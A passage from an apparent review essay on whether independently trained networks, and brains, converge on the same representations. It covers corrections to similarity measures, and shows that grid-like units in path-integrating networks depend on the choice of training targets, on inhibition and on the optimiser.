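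Some of that trend came from how similarity was measured. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider layers raise the similarity that unrelated representations show by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would be about three standard deviations above the average by chance, and the extra comparisons between deeper models would raise it further.

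To estimate the chance level, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items corresponded between the two models. After they corrected for chance, the similarity of the overall layouts no longer grew much with model size, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours still did. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. For example, if one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 30, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third item is much farther from its neighbour in the second.

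The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over layers can remove the trend in overall similarity, so they regard convergence of the whole layout as an open question.

Architecture is another possible shared bias. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that models with random, untrained weights resembled one another more than trained models did. Among the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on problems the models failed to solve. Training may have replaced one kind of similarity with another, so architecture does not necessarily explain all the similarity that remained after training. But a high similarity score alone is not evidence that two models learned the same thing.

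*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring from the agreement between models that they all represent a single underlying reality. A more ordinary explanation for much of the agreement is that large models learn from overlapping collections of human text and images.

### Grid cells in the brain

Grid cells allow a direct comparison between evolved and trained systems. A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Researchers discovered these cells in rats in 2005. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) lists similar findings in mice and bats, in monkeys moving their gaze, and, from brain scans, in humans. These species are all mammals and may have inherited grid cells from one ancestor, so the number of species is weak evidence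 that any task requires them.

Neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. The cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. A one-dimensional example shows why this is useful. Suppose three modules have 3, 4 and 5 cells, with patterns that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps. At position 17, the active cells are numbers 2, 1 and 2 (the remainders when 17 is divided by 3, 4 and 5). One step forward advances every module by one, to 0, 2 and 3, which is the code for position 18. The same rule updates the code at every position, and the twelve cells can distinguish 60 positions. Place cells, each of which fires at a single position, would need 60 cells to do this.

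### Grid cells in trained networks

In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained to navigate. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found lattices that were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues found hexagonal ones in a larger network. If path integration alone reliably produced grid cells, these results would have been a striking case of evolution and gradient descent converging.

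In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, optimisers and outputs. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed grid-like units. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) puts the share at about 10 percent, counting networks with just one such unit.

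The decisive choice was the form of the output. Networks that had to report coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks whose output units each had a single bump of activity around a preferred place. Grids appeared when each bump also had a ring of inhibition around it. A calculation along one dimension shows why. Let an output unit's activity at distance $x$ from its preferred place be a narrow bump minus a bump twice as wide:

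$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}-b\,e^{-x^2/8\sigma^2}.$$

The strength of a repeating pattern with frequency $k$ in this curve is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-2b\,e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}.$$

Without inhibition ($b=0$), this is largest at $k=0$, where the pattern does not repeat. With $b=½$, it is largest for a pattern that repeats every $6.5\sigma$, or 78 centimetres if $\sigma$ is 12 centimetres. The training targets therefore already favour one spacing, and wider bumps favour a larger one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the targets set the spacing of the grids. They also found only one spacing per network, whereas a brain has several modules, each with its own spacing.

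Even suitable targets did not always produce grids. In a dense search of settings that theory had identified as promising, one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard grid-producing setup, and two repeats of that run with different random seeds failed. When Schaeffer and colleagues made each output unit respond to several places, over areas of varied size, as real place cells do, the networks tracked position equally well without grids.

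Sorscher and colleagues, who defend a link between path integration and grids, trained three quite different architectures. In all three, broad bumps gave square lattices, inhibition gave irregular patterns, and inhibition combined with a ban on negative activity or weights gave hexagons. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one architecture. But one of the three networks did not perform path integration, which supports Schaeffer's view that the targets matter more than the task.

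The two groups also disagree about whether bumps without inhibition can produce lattices. According to their critics, Sorscher and colleagues released code in which such bumps did produce them. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) found that those lattices disappeared when they reduced dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser to SGD, although the networks could still track their position.

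Later work makes it clearer what path integration contributes. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review models that encode position with limited activity and no negative firing. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are the best code in every case they examined. When neurons are scarce, the best code depends on two further conditions:

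| | Training rewards any extra separation between positions | Training rewards separating only positions that are still easily confused |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

Models without path integration can produce hexagonal lattices under some other objectives, but the lattices do not line up as they do within a module in the brain. Path integration therefore seems to explain an important part of grid cells' structure, though it isn't sufficient to produce them. A selection theorem for grid cells would also need the other conditions as premises.

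### Agreement across optimisers

Networks trained with different random seeds can all develop a structure that a small change to training would remove. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks developed grid-like units with every seed tested, but one change to the training setup cut the number of these units in one part of the network from 58 to 3. Place cells, by contrast, appeared under nearly all settings.

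Agreement across optimisers is better evidence than agreement across seeds because it makes an optimiser's own bias a less likely explanation. If the possible bias in the earlier calculation comes from the optimiser, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however many seeds are used. If a second optimiser, with an independent 10 percent chance of such a bias, also always produces the structure, the limit rises to 100.

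Finding the same feature under two optimisers is less informative if the two experiments share something else that could cause it. In *Learning grid cells by predictive coding*, Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024) replaced the usual training method with a learning rule closer to those that neuroscientists propose for the brain, and grid cells still appeared. This is evidence against the training method being the cause, but they used targets with inhibition around each bump, so the targets could still be. Results can be more conclusive when the optimisers produce different features, as with the special axes that appear under Adam but not under SGD.

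Evolution differs from gradient descent more than two versions of gradient descent differ from each other, so a feature shared by brains and trained networks could be especially good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the process that produced it. For grid cells, though, researchers already knew what they hoped to find when they chose the networks' outputs and settings. The match would be much stronger evidence if they had fixed those choices before looking at the units.

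### Similar units with different roles

Two systems can work differently even when their representations really match. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units that both encode the animal's position, but one network's output depends only on the first unit and the other's only on the second. Their hidden activity is identical, so any measure that compares it gives a perfect similarity score. But disabling the first unit disrupts the output of one network and leaves the other's unchanged.

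Predicting brain activity from a network's activity has a similar weakness. Some navigation networks predicted neural recordings from mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in networks of this kind. They suspect that the networks predicted well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which makes it easier to fit the recordings statistically.

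Grid cells seem to have different roles in brains and in standard trained networks. In the leading model of the brain, grid cells help perform path integration. They excite other cells that respond both to the same lattice and to a direction of movement, and these pass activity back to grid cells shifted in that direction. Estimates of the connections between real cells fit this pattern. Chu et al. (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, found that in trained networks, velocity signals first reach band cells, which fire in parallel stripes and each track movement along one direction. Grid cells then combine the band cells' results into a location.

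Losing grid cells can affect mice and trained networks differently. Dorrell and Whittington describe mice that became worse at path integration after a genetic change disrupted their grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact. They also describe trained networks that could still perform path integration without their grid cells.
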